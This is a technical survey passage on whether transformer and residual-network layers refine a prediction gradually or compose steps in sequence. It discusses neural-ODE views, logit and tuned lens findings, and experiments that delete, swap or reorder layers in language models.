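An ordinary differential equation (ODE) specifies how fast a state changes at every moment, and Euler's method solves it approximately by taking short straight steps. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2018) popularised the observation that a residual network has the same form. If each of N blocks adds 1/N times its function,

`h_(n+1) = h_n + (1/N)·f_n(h_n)`

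then depth plays the role of time, and more layers mean shorter steps along the same curve. This is smooth refinement in its purest form.

This reading requires neighbouring layers to change the state in similar ways, as well as taking small steps. If one layer moves the state left and the next moves it right, the path is not a smooth curve, even if both moves are tiny. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (Sander, Ablin and Peyré, 2022) gives a bound on the gap between the network and the ODE. In the simplest case, where the updates do not depend on the state, the gap is at most C/(2N), where N is the number of layers and C is the maximum rate at which the layer function changes with depth. Neighbouring layers are 1/N apart, so if their functions differ by a fixed amount d, then C is d·N and the bound stays at d/2 however many layers there are.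 The bound shrinks to zero only if neighbours become more alike as the network gets deeper. Sander and colleagues also trained a 300-layer network in which the paths of different inputs cross, which the solutions of an ODE cannot do.

Training might maintain this similarity. Two neighbouring layers receive nearly the same state and gradient, so if their weights start out close, they should stay close. Sander and colleagues proved this for networks with linear blocks, provided that the initial loss is small. *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (2023) proves that an ODE limit can still hold after training. But according to *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (2022), the ODE limit requires initial weights that vary smoothly from layer to layer. Independent random weights, suitably scaled, lead instead to a stochastic equation, in which the state follows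 a jagged random path.

In *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021) examined the trained weights of fully connected networks with up to about 10,000 layers. With tanh, a smooth activation function, the weights varied smoothly with depth after rescaling. With ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, a substantial part of the variation between neighbouring layers looked like noise. The ReLU networks also had a separate scaling factor for each layer, and its sign flipped repeatedly along the network. Neither the tanh nor the ReLU weights scaled with depth as the standard ODE reading assumes.

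Liu and colleagues measured the angle between the updates of neighbouring layers in the language model Pythia-410m. The angles were typically large, so one layer's update does little to predict the direction of the next. They consider this inconsistent with smooth dynamics, but not conclusive without a reference for comparison. The result is evidence against smooth refinement but does not rule out ensemble averaging.

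### What the architecture permits and what training favours

None of these arguments shows that residual connections force a network to refine. Tracr's compiled transformers also use additive updates, but they compose operations sequentially. Additive updates make refinement easy because a block that adds nothing leaves the state intact, but whether a particular network refines depends on its learned weights.

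Training may find refinement first because layers that must work in sequence get very small gradients at the start. Suppose that layer 2 writes b = v·a² and layer 3 writes c = w·b, with v and w both initially close to zero. The gradient for v is proportional to w, and the gradient for w is proportional to v, so both are tiny, and changing one layer helps little until the other has changed. A layer that can improve c directly gets a useful gradient immediately. Veit and colleagues measured an exponential decay of gradients along longer paths, which is consistent with this explanation.

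This gives refinement only an initial advantage, which gradient descent can overcome, as it did when it produced induction heads in the two-layer transformers that Elhage and colleagues trained. Image classification also gives networks little need to compose. A 14-layer network does nearly as well on CIFAR-10 as a 110-layer one, so most blocks of the deeper network had no additional step they needed to perform. A task with a long chain of dependent steps would push training more strongly toward composition.

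## Reading predictions from intermediate layers

A transformer normally converts its residual stream into a next-token distribution only after the last layer. Researchers can apply the same conversion earlier, for example after layer 5 or layer 20, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. This gives one distribution per layer, and much of the evidence for gradual refinement in language models comes from how these distributions change across layers.

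### The logit lens

The simplest version is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It has four steps.

1. Run the model on a text and save h_l, the stream on entry to layer l, at one token position.
2. Apply the model's final layer norm to h_l.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix W_U to get logits.
4. Apply the softmax function to get probabilities.

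Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, compare this with what the model itself does:

`final logits = LayerNorm(h_l + all later updates) · W_U`

`LogitLens(h_l) = LayerNorm(h_l) · W_U`

The lens sets the later updates to zero, so its result is the output of the model with layer l and all later layers removed.

nostalgebraist applied the lens to the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The earliest layers gave either nonsense or shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and later layers gave better ones. After "model with 175", an intermediate guess was "million" and the final prediction was a comma (the text continued with "billion"). In most cases, the token that finally came first was already near the top of the ranking by the middle layers. The KL divergence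 from the final distribution changed abruptly at the first layer and then fell smoothly.

One example did not fit this pattern. The test text contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated it up to the word "say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked poorly until the last few layers. Since the model could copy the word, it must have kept the information somewhere, but the lens did not show it.

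The post also suggests that changes might be smooth because training usually includes weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. If one layer makes a change of size 1, the penalty is 1. If four layers each make a quarter of the change, it is 4 × (1/4)², or 0.25. Weight decay therefore favours spreading a change over many layers. This only helps if the change can be split, and squaring a number and then doubling the result can't be split this way.

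### Why the lens fails on some models

The logit lens works only if intermediate layers store predictions in the format that the unembedding matrix decodes. Suppose the stream has two dimensions and, ignoring layer norm, the first is the logit for "all" and the second is the logit for "the". A middle layer might store evidence for "all" in the second dimension, and a later layer might swap the two. If the stream between those layers is (0, 2), the lens gives "the" a probability of 0.88, while the model's output gives "all" a probability of 0.88.

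Belrose and colleagues found such failures in several model families. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on their example text. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

They also measured the lens's bias by averaging its distributions over many positions and comparing this average with the final layer's average. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was 4 to 5 bits. The same divergence was only 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models from one family that differ about 75-fold in size.

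Belrose and colleagues give two reasons. First, the later updates may not average to zero. If the last ten layers add roughly the same vector to every stream, the model relies on that vector, but the lens leaves it out. Second, the stream's format changes with depth. In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two dimensions with extremely large values, and even without these, the stream's statistics differ more between layers that are further apart.

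### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for both problems by transforming the stream before decoding it:

`TunedLens_l(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l · h_l + b_l)`

A_l is a square matrix that changes the format, and b_l is a constant vector that stands in for the average of the missing updates. In the two-dimensional example, A_l would swap the dimensions back. Each layer has its own A_l and b_l, which initially leave the stream unchanged. Gradient descent then adjusts them, with the language model's weights frozen, to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's. Because the target is the model's own output rather than the true next token, training does not push the lens to predict better than the model does.

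On Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell with depth. It also had much less bias than the logit lens, and it worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

The falling curve does not show that the layers refine a prediction. An image network that composed edges into shapes and shapes into faces would also produce a falling curve, because each stage is a better basis for predicting the image's category than the one before. The same curve appears in Mamba and RWKV, recurrent language models with residual connections but without standard attention. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) trained tuned lenses on both in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, and perplexity again fell steadily with depth.

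Applying a lens trained on one layer to another layer is a more specific test. If all layers updated one prediction in one format, a single lens would work on every layer. In Pythia 12B, a lens usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest increase in loss. The increase tended to be smaller when the two layers' streams had more similar statistics (a rank correlation of −0.78). This supports a shared format over short stretches of the network. But neighbouring streams would be similar whatever the updates were for, because each layer adds only a small update to the stream.

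Belrose and colleagues ran two causal checks to test whether the lens relies on the same information as the model. They first searched for the directions in the stream that most affected the lens's output when the value along them was replaced with its average. They then made the same replacements in the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model. For the second check, they took the ten most important directions in Pythia 160M and substituted values from a different text. The lens's prediction and the model's output tended to shift the same way, more so in later layers.

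They also repeated the gradient measurement that Jastrzębski and colleagues had made on image networks. In every layer of Pythia 6.9B, at least 95% of the updates pointed slightly or more down the loss gradient. The cosines between update and gradient were larger than chance but never exceeded 0.05 in size, so nearly all of each update was orthogonal to the gradient, as in the image networks. The orthogonal part could include intermediate results for later layers to use.

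### Early guesses and what happens to them

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the tuned lens to find the top-ranked token at each layer. They gave GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B the beginnings of Wikipedia paragraphs and grouped the top predictions by how common the token is. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the first layer's top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of final predictions. About 80% of these early common-token predictions had changed by the final layer, as had nearly all of the first-layer predictions that were rare tokens.

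They call this pattern "guess-then-refine". In their explanation, early layers have gathered little context, so the best guess is a common word, and later layers refine that guess as they gather more context.

Later layers can overturn an early guess by refining it or by erasing it. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "the" and "York", and the early layers give them logits of 3 and 0. If later layers add 5 to "York" and leave "the" unchanged, "York" becomes the top prediction, but "the" keeps a probability of 0.12 because the first estimate is still part of the sum. If they also subtract 3 from "the", its probability falls below 0.01 and nothing remains of the first estimate. Only the first case is refinement in the sense of successive corrections to one quantity. The overturn rate cannot distinguish the two cases because the top prediction changes in both. A researcher could distinguish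 them by altering the early estimate and checking whether the final probabilities shift with it. The 20% of guesses that survive are also ambiguous, since later layers could reach the same common word independently.

The early guesses may also come from the lens itself. Because of how it is trained, a tuned lens outputs the average of the model's final distributions when the stream contains no useful information. Suppose the model gives "the" a probability of 0.4 in each of three contexts, and gives the remaining 0.6 to "cat" in the first, "bank" in the second and "rain" in the third. The average is 0.4 for "the" and 0.2 for each of the others. A lens without information would therefore rank "the" first in all three contexts, and the final layer's top word would differ every time, even if no layer had ever favoured "the".

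Gupta and colleagues ran two checks for bias in the lens. In the first, the lens's average probability for common tokens matched the final layer's, but the uninformed lens in the example passes this check too. In the second, they reduced the loss for "the" by a factor of 1,000 and retrained the lens. A lens that got no information from the stream would then have been unlikely to favour the word, but "the" was still the second most common top prediction in early layers. This suggests that the early stream contains something that favours it.

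The logit lens shows the opposite, with tokens outside the 1,000 most common dominating the early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the lens's inability to decode those layers, which is plausible given its record on other models. Even so, the evidence for early guesses depends on the choice of lens.

Easier tokens reached the top rank in earlier layers. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, words such as "the" and "this" first ranked top at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. If the early layers nearly always favour common words, some of this difference is due to chance, because an early guess may happen to match when the final answer is a common word. The researchers found the same order when they recorded the last time a token crossed each rank threshold, which reduces this problem.

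They found a similar gradient within facts that span several tokens. For correct three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token became the top prediction at around layer 27, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. For example, the model needs fewer layers to predict "City" once "New" and "York" are in the text.

Sequential composition predicts that simple inputs finish early, but refinement can produce the same result if the starting estimate is already close to the answer. Difficulty is only loosely related to depth. In Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the layer at which an answer stopped changing and the point in training at which the model had settled on that answer. It ranged from 0.16 to 0.66 across 11 tasks. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) correlates the layer at which the answer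 stopped changing with whether the answer was wrong, in five models. Of these correlations, 97% were positive, but 80% were below 0.3.

### Two phases in multiple-choice questions

Gupta and colleagues also found that earlier and later layers play different roles within a single task. They gave the models questions with fixed options, including MMLU, an exam with answers A to D, and SST, which asks whether a sentence is positive or negative. In roughly the first half of the layers, the valid options rose to the top of the tuned lens's ranking. In the second half, those options changed order until one settled in first place.

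They tested this by activation patching, which copies a state from one run of a model into another. They saved the stream at the answer position while the model processed an SST question, then inserted it at the same layer and position while the model processed an MMLU question. Pythia-6.9B still answered A, B, C or D when they patched early layers, but it answered the exam question with "positive" or "negative" when they patched after a transition in the middle layers.

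This experiment, which does not use a lens, is better evidence of sequential structure than the rankings. Before the transition, later layers can still collect the right options from the rest of the prompt, but after it, they use whatever options are already there. The later stage therefore depends on the earlier one's finished result. But the test only counts which set of options the answer comes from. It does not establish that the model chooses an option afterwards, because the inserted state could already contain the answer to the SST question.

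Gupta and colleagues used the lens to locate the transition, taking it to be the first layer at which all of the top-ranked tokens are valid options. This worked well in three of the four models. In Llama3-8B it placed the transition too late, because similar but invalid tokens, such as "neutral" and lowercase letters, still ranked near the top after the layer where patching showed the change.

*The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) describes a later point, where the ranking of the answer options becomes fixed. In a Qwen model this happens at layer 25. Across four models and four datasets, the boundary was sharper for options labelled with letters or Arabic numerals than for Roman numerals, so its sharpness depends partly on how the question is written.

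### The order in which top tokens settle

A token settles at the layer after which its rank no longer changes. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) applied the logit lens to GPT2-XL on 60,000 tokens of news text and recorded where each of the five highest-ranked tokens settled. They tended to settle in order of rank. In one example, the top token, "toy", settled at layer 44, the second, "ball", at layer 45 and the third, "ribbon", at layer 46. The same order appeared in an image model and, for the first three places, in a speech model.

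The researchers propose that the model performs separate tasks in order, determining the top token, then the second-ranked token, and so on. A simple classifier given a layer's residual stream identified with 91.4% accuracy which of five such tasks the layer was on, where chance is 20%. The researchers argue that the sharp transitions between tasks challenge the view that layers gradually refine a prediction.

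Lioubashevski and colleagues also tried to trigger a transition. They took two positions in a text where the model predicted the same token but settled on it at different depths, for example layers 25 and 40. When they inserted the early position's stream from layer 25 into layer 26 of the late one, the prediction often settled there immediately. Inserting a stream from before the settling layer almost never had this effect. They interpret this as a switch that the settling layer turns on. The result would be unsurprising even without a switch, because after the settling layer the predicted token is already ranked first and the remaining layers of the original run left it there, whereas before that layer the top token still had to change at least once.

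Another finding from the same paper also weighs against separate learned tasks. An untrained GPT2-XL with random weights settled its first four places in order too. The authors conclude that the effect comes from the architecture. If so, the ordering is not evidence that training taught the model to work through the tokens one at a time.

Gradual change can also produce this order. Suppose the four highest final logits are 4.0, 3.0, 2.6 and 2.4. While the remaining layers can still change the difference between two logits by up to 0.7, first place is fixed because its lead is 1.0, but second and third can still swap. Once the remaining layers can change a difference by only 0.3, second place is fixed too, but third and fourth can still swap. Each place becomes fixed at a definite layer even though the logits change only slightly at each step. Among many random scores, the gaps tend to be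 widest at the top, which could explain why an untrained model behaves the same way.

### Averages and single tokens

The smooth curves of perplexity and KL divergence are averages over many tokens, and averaging can hide jumps in the predictions for individual tokens. Suppose a model processes 20 tokens, and the prediction for a different one settles abruptly at each layer from 11 to 30. The share of settled predictions then rises by 5 percentage points per layer, although no individual prediction changes gradually.

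The same happens with KL divergence. Each of the 20 tokens in the table starts at a divergence of 3. In the first case, each token drops to zero in a single layer, and in the second, every token falls by 0.15 per layer.

| After layer | Mean divergence, both cases | Standard deviation, abrupt | Standard deviation, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 2.25 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 20 | 1.50 | 1.5 | 0 |
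| 25 | 0.75 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |

The means are identical, and only the spread between tokens distinguishes the two cases. Real tokens differ in difficulty, so a large spread would not prove that they change abruptly. Measuring the share of each token's total change that happens in its largest single step would be more informative. In this example, that share is 100% for the abrupt tokens and 5% for the gradual ones.

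Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, used the logit lens to follow individual tokens through six open models of about 7 to 21 billion parameters. In five of the six models, the top prediction settled in the last quarter of the layers for more than half of the tokens. The share ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B. But the mean KL divergence fell gradually with depth in gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B, the two models for which Hu plots it.

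These figures also affect how far the ordering result extends to newer models. Lioubashevski and colleagues analysed only tokens whose top prediction settled within the first 85% of the layers. In gpt-oss-20B, the median token settles at 87% of the depth, so the same rule would exclude at least half of its tokens. The low figure for Llama-3.1-8B may be partly due to repetitive output, since one run of 2,048 tokens contained only 45 distinct ones.

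Late settling does not by itself show an abrupt computation. The top prediction changes whenever one probability overtakes another, even if the two only move from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51. Hu also measured entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. Entropy rises and then falls with depth, and in gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B the fall follows the same S-shaped curve for most tokens after rescaling. But rescaling hides how abrupt the fall is, because a token that takes one layer to get from the top of the curve to the bottom looks the same as one that takes ten.

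Averages are more informative when they change sharply. If inputs changed at different layers, the average would change gradually, so a sharp change means that many inputs change at about the same layer. *The Hard Decision Layer* reports an average of this kind, in which the ranking of options becomes fixed at layer 25.

### What a lens infers and what it misses

A trained lens can show a prediction that the model hasn't computed yet. Suppose a model's layer 6 MLP raises the logit of "Francisco" after the token "San". The embedding of "San" is in the residual stream from the start, so a tuned lens for layer 1 can learn to map it directly to "Francisco" and show the answer five layers early. Training the lens on the model's own output prevents it from learning facts that are absent from the model, but it can still learn a step that the model performs later. The causal checks don't rule this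 out either, because removing the direction for "San" would change both the lens's prediction and the model's.

Lenses can also miss steps entirely. In Tracr's `frac_prevs` model, the output variable stays empty until Attn 2, so a logit lens would not show the effect of MLP 1. A tuned lens would not show it either, because an affine map could already get the information in `is_x` from the embedding.

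*PatchLens* (2026) likewise notes that, in trained models, information used later may never appear as a top-ranked token. *LatentLens* (2026) gives an example from language models that also process images. Compared with the logit lens, the tuned lens raised the share of interpretable read-outs at image positions by 1.8 percentage points in one model pair and lowered it in the other three. A different method made far more of the same states interpretable, so the states held information that the two lenses could not decode.

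The estimated layer of a decision also depends on how it is measured. In *Hidden Commitment* (2026), the researchers looked for the layer at which a model begins to favour one of two possible answers. Across 30 items, the median was layer 4.5 when they compared the logit-lens probabilities of the answers' first tokens, layer 11 when they tracked a particular internal direction, and layer 15 when they used only attention. They suggest that the direction reflects a preference already present in earlier layers.

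*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the logit lens as correlational. The lens can show when a prediction becomes readable, but identifying the component that produced it requires changing the model's activity. *Hidden Commitment* did this for the state at layer 11 by patching individual attention heads. One head in that layer restored about 65% of the state on average over 14 pairs of prompts, which the paper treats as preliminary evidence that attention carries the information there.

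## Removing, swapping and replacing layers

Researchers can also remove, swap or replace layers and measure how the output changes. Removing a layer means skipping it, so the residual stream passes that point unchanged. Swapping exchanges the positions of two layers, and replacing overwrites one layer with a copy of another. The altered model still runs because the residual stream has the same width throughout, and in most of these experiments researchers don't retrain the model.

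### Deleting one layer at a time

Veit and colleagues found that most blocks in a residual image network can be removed one at a time without much harm to performance. Belrose and colleagues ran the same test on language models and found that only the first layer was crucial.

*Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* extends the test to 16 models from five families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers deleted each layer in turn, and separately swapped each pair of adjacent layers, while the models processed about a million tokens of text. The altered models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy, which is how often the highest-ranked token is the actual next token. Changes to middle layers did little harm, but changes to the first or last layer were catastrophic on three standard benchmarks, so the 72–95% range presumably leaves out the worst cases.

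*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports the effects of deleting layers from GPT-2-Medium, which has 24 layers numbered from 0. Deleting layer 5, 13 or 15 alone raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4% respectively. Deleting all three raised it by 22.3%, more than the 18% expected from compounding the separate increases. The model kept 96.6% of its accuracy on six benchmarks without layer 5, but 62.5% without layer 0.

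Averages over many tokens can hide decisive steps in these experiments, as they can in predictions read from intermediate layers. If each layer of a 20-layer model performed a necessary step for a different 5% of tokens, deleting any one layer would still leave 95% of the predictions intact.

The choice of test text matters for the same reason. Garcia deleted layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by only 2.5%. The model kept about 96% of its accuracy on HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, two multiple-choice benchmarks, but only 74.9% on LAMBADA, which asks for the exact last word of a passage. Measuring perplexity alone would have made the layer look nearly redundant.

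### Self-repair, mismatch and layer dropping

A deletion can also do little harm because later components make up for it. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues removed an attention sublayer from a language model, found that a later attention sublayer changed its output to compensate, and named this the hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024) found this self-repair in several model families when they removed single attention heads, although it was incomplete and varied from text to text. Part of the repair came from the final layer norm, which scales up the remaining contributions when one is missing.

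Because of self-repair, the effect of deleting a component understates what it does in the intact model. If a head adds 2.0 to the logit of the correct token, but removing the head lowers the final logit by only 0.6, later components have supplied the other 1.4. The toy network for smooth refinement behaves this way too, because its third layer adds more when the second is missing. Smooth refinement therefore predicts self-repair, but a composed model could also show it if it contained a backup component that performs a step only when the usual result is missing.

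Deleting a layer can also make it seem more important than it is. The next layer receives a stream unlike those it received during training, and it may respond badly even if it did not need the deleted layer's result. In *Ghosted Layers*, Yun, Jo and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the damage from layer removal to this mismatch. Their remedy, which needs no training, is to run a small set of texts through the model, calculate the linear map that best reconstructs the change the deleted layers would have made, and insert it at the gap. The map can correct the mismatch, but it can also replace any roughly linear part of the deleted computation, so the performance it restores does not measure the effect of the mismatch alone.

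Some models tolerate the removal of layers because their training skipped layers. LayerDrop (2019) skips random layers during training so that users can remove layers afterwards. LayerSkip (2024) skips later layers more often than early ones and also trains the model to make predictions from intermediate layers. The robustness of models trained with either method is not evidence about what ordinary training favours. GPT-2's training used ordinary dropout, which sets random individual values to zero and may also encourage some redundancy.

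### Four proposed stages

*Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* interprets the uneven effects of deletion as a sign that inference has four stages:

1. In detokenization, the first layers combine each token with its local context, for instance to join the parts of a word.
2. In feature engineering, the model iteratively refines features that are specific to the task or to the things the text mentions.
3. In prediction ensembling, many components contribute to a set of plausible next tokens.
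4. In residual calibration, the last layers suppress irrelevant features and settle the final distribution.

The version published at NeurIPS keeps the 72–95% range from earlier versions. It calls the four stages a hypothesis, where an earlier version called them a framework, and renames the last stage, previously "residual sharpening".

The evidence for refinement in the second stage comes from swaps in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. When an MLP in the first half of the network was moved to its neighbour's position, its output was more like the neighbour's usual output there than its own usual output. Its output therefore depended heavily on the residual stream it received, as one would expect if neighbours work on the same features. In the second half, neighbouring MLPs had nearly orthogonal outputs, and each MLP's output changed little after a swap.

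For the third stage, the researchers trained classifiers to predict from individual neurons whether the next token ends in "-ing". A classifier that combined many neurons did better than any single-neuron classifier, and occasionally better than the language model itself. The neurons' errors must therefore differ enough to partly cancel, which is a condition for ensemble averaging. However, the classifier's weights were learned separately from the model's, so this result does not show that the model combines the same neurons equally well.

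Part of the evidence for the fourth stage is that running blocks of five layers twice in the second half of a model lowered the entropy of its predictions, making the model more confident. Neurons that lower the logits of particular tokens are also most common near the end of the model.

The proposal combines the two accounts of depth. The stages occur in order, and the model builds predictions from features that earlier layers have prepared, but within the second and third stages the layers refine existing results. The researchers acknowledge that the boundaries are approximate and that one layer can take part in several stages. Deleting one layer at a time provides little evidence about how the stages depend on each other, because most of each stage stays in place.

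### What a swap tests

A short calculation shows what it means when two layers can change places without harm. Let f and g be neighbouring layers, where f(x) is what the first layer adds to a stream x. In the normal order the result is

`x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)) ≈ x + f + g + J_g f`

On the right, f and g stand for f(x) and g(x). J_g is the Jacobian of g, the matrix that gives the change in g's output for a small change in its input. J_g f is therefore the part of g's output that depends on what f has just written. If g runs first, the corresponding term is J_f g, so the two orders differ by

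`J_g f − J_f g`

The same method gives the leading effect of the other changes.

| Change | New output | Difference from normal, to first order |
|---|---|---|
| Delete f | x + g(x) | −f − J_g f |
| Interchange f and g | x + g(x) + f(x + g(x)) | J_f g − J_g f |
| Replace f with a copy of g | x + g(x) + g(x + g(x)) | (g − f) + J_g (g − f) |
| Run both on x and add the results | x + f(x) + g(x) | −J_g f |

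Swapping two layers leaves f and g intact and changes only the cross-terms, which are often small. If each layer changes the stream by 5%, and a 5% change in its input changes its update by 5%, the cross-terms are only about 0.25% of the stream. Layers that make small updates will then pass a swap test almost automatically.

The difference is zero if neither layer reads what the other writes. In the compiled four-step program from the discussion of Tracr, for example, swapping the two MLPs that check for "x" changes nothing, although deleting either one breaks the program. A model can therefore tolerate a swap because the two layers perform independent steps of a sequential computation, without any refinement.

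The cross-terms can also be large but equal. Suppose one layer closes half of the gap between a value and 8, and the next closes a quarter of the remaining gap. Starting from 0, the value goes to 4 and then 5. In the opposite order, it goes to 2 and then 5. In both orders the second update depends on the first, but the result is the same because both layers move the value towards the same target. If the second layer's target were 6, the order would change the result.

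If swapping two layers does no harm, this shows only that they approximately commute on the test inputs. The layers could be performing independent steps or making corrections towards a shared target. A harmful swap is more informative because it shows that at least one of the layers depends on what the other writes.

Swapping two layers that are d positions apart reverses the order of 2d − 1 pairs of layers (five pairs when d is 3), because each of the two also moves past every layer between them. Swapping distant layers could therefore do more harm than swapping neighbours because more small cross-terms add up, even if distant layers depend on each other no more than neighbours do.

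### Changing the whole middle of the stack

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) changed many layers at once. They kept a model's first and last layers in place and altered a band of middle layers, widening it step by step. Their main models were Llama2-7B, with 32 layers, and BERT-Large, a 24-layer model that reads text in both directions. They tested Llama2 on five benchmarks and rescaled the scores so that 0 was random guessing and 1 was the intact model's performance. They did not retrain Llama2, but the standard test for BERT includes some fine-tuning, which gave BERT a chance to adapt.

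They tried six changes to the band:

- skip it;
- run its layers in reverse;
- run its layers in random order, averaged over ten orders;
- give all its layers the same input and average their outputs;
- do the same but feed the average back in, three times in all;
- replace every layer in it with a copy of the model's centre layer.

In Llama2, the repeated parallel version did the least damage, followed by random order, reverse order, a single parallel pass and skipping. Copies of the centre layer did by far the most damage, soon reducing performance to chance.

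Reordering the layers did less harm than skipping them, so they still contributed usefully when they ran on unfamiliar inputs. This limits how closely the middle of the model can resemble a compiled program with one long chain of steps. If every step needed the result of the one before, only the first step would work in reverse order, and reversing the middle layers would do almost as much harm as removing them. Reversal could do less harm to a program with many short chains, especially if most test questions need only a few of them.

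The calculation for swaps also explains why a random order works better than reverse order. Reversing ten layers flips the order of all 45 pairs of layers, while a random order flips 22.5 of them on average. Sun and colleagues likewise suggest that a random order preserves more of the original order.

They repeated the parallel band for a different reason. A layer might contribute only after another layer has written something relevant, just as a painter who adds wheels needs the body of the car to be there first. Repeating the band would let such layers contribute on a later pass. They found that the best number of repetitions was roughly proportional to the number of layers in the band, except when they ran nearly all the layers in parallel.

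This proportionality may have a simpler explanation. Averaging the outputs of M layers leaves the stream intact but reduces each layer's contribution to 1/M of its normal size. Repeating the band about M times would restore the total contribution to roughly its normal size. The benefit of repetition therefore can't be credited entirely to layers needing one another's outputs. Summing the layers' updates instead of averaging them would separate the two explanations.

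Sun and colleagues conclude from the failure of the copies that middle layers share a format but perform different functions. The failure does show that the layers don't all compute the same function, but it doesn't rule out ensemble averaging, because copies of one layer make the same errors, which cannot cancel out.

According to a summary of related work reproduced by Zyphra, an AI company, Gromov and colleagues pruned a block of consecutive layers, which they chose by measuring how similar the stream was before and after it. They then repaired the damage with a small amount of fine-tuning, training small additional matrices while keeping the original weights fixed. They suggest that the robustness they found means either that training makes poor use of the parameters in the deeper layers or that the shallow layers play a critical role in storing knowledge.

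If a pruned model performs well after fine-tuning, fewer layers are enough for the task, but the remaining layers may have learned to do something they did not do before. Garcia found that 200 steps of comparable fine-tuning reversed 48–60% of the increase in perplexity caused by pruning Qwen3-8B.

### Mathematics and reasoning

In experiments by Sun and colleagues, scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and ARC, a set of science exam questions, fell fastest under most changes to the layers. Scores on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which test common sense, fell more slowly. When the middle layers ran in parallel, performance declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a sign that some reasoning within a single pass through the model depends on layer order.

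The parallel result is the best evidence for that reading, because running layers in parallel keeps every layer and only stops them from using earlier results. The other results are less specific, since scores on GSM8K and ARC also fell fastest when the researchers skipped layers. These tasks may be more sensitive to any kind of damage.

GSM8K also requires longer answers than the other benchmarks. A model has to write out a solution, and one wrong token can spoil it. If damage lowers the chance of a correct token from 99.9% to 99%, the chance of getting 100 tokens in a row right falls from 90% to 37%. The same damage would hardly change a multiple-choice score. Answer length cannot explain the decline on ARC, however, because ARC is multiple-choice. An example that Sun and colleagues examined suggests that the errors on GSM8K may come from the arithmetic itself.

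Pruned models have a similar weakness. Sun and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues found models with whole layers removed did worse on factual questions and long answers, and that retraining did not make up the loss. Good perplexity after pruning is therefore weak evidence that the missing layers did nothing necessary. Arithmetic is a better test of sequential composition than ordinary text, but researchers should compare answers of equal length and difficulty before attributing a difference to the order of the layers.

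### When replacement and interchange disagree

Researchers often call two layers equivalent without saying by which test. Garcia compares two tests, replacement and interchange. In both, the distance between two layers is the KL divergence between the next-token distributions of the original and altered models, averaged over a set of texts. For replacement, Garcia copies each layer over the other in turn and keeps the larger of the two averages.

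On GPT-2-Medium, layers 4 and 5 had the lowest replacement distance, 0.036, and 98 of the 276 pairs were below 0.10. Pairs that included the first or last layer were above 2. Garcia reports that interchange gives about the same value as replacement in this model. The supporting figures list the average of the two directions for layers 4 and 5 as 0.001, which cannot be right if the larger direction is 0.036, because the average would then be at least 0.018.

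The tests gave very different results on some newer models. Garcia also used each distance to choose layers to remove, one from each of the closest pairs.

| Model | Lowest replacement distance | Lowest interchange distance | Rise in perplexity, three layers chosen by replacement | Rise in perplexity, three layers chosen by interchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.171 | 0.056 | 48.2% | 10.3% |
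| Pythia-1.4B | 0.096 | 0.023 | 172.0% | 61.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.005 | 0.001 | 39.1% | 40.3% |

In Qwen3-8B, no pair that Garcia tested came close to passing the replacement test, but 18 of 102 pairs had an interchange distance below 0.10. Neighbouring layers there evidently do different things, even though their order matters little. In Llama-3.1-8B, most neighbours passed both tests, and the two distances led to equally good choices. *SHARP* (2025), which proposes sharing MLP weights between neighbouring layers, likewise reports that replacing one layer's MLP with its neighbour's usually left perplexity about the same, except at the first and last layers.

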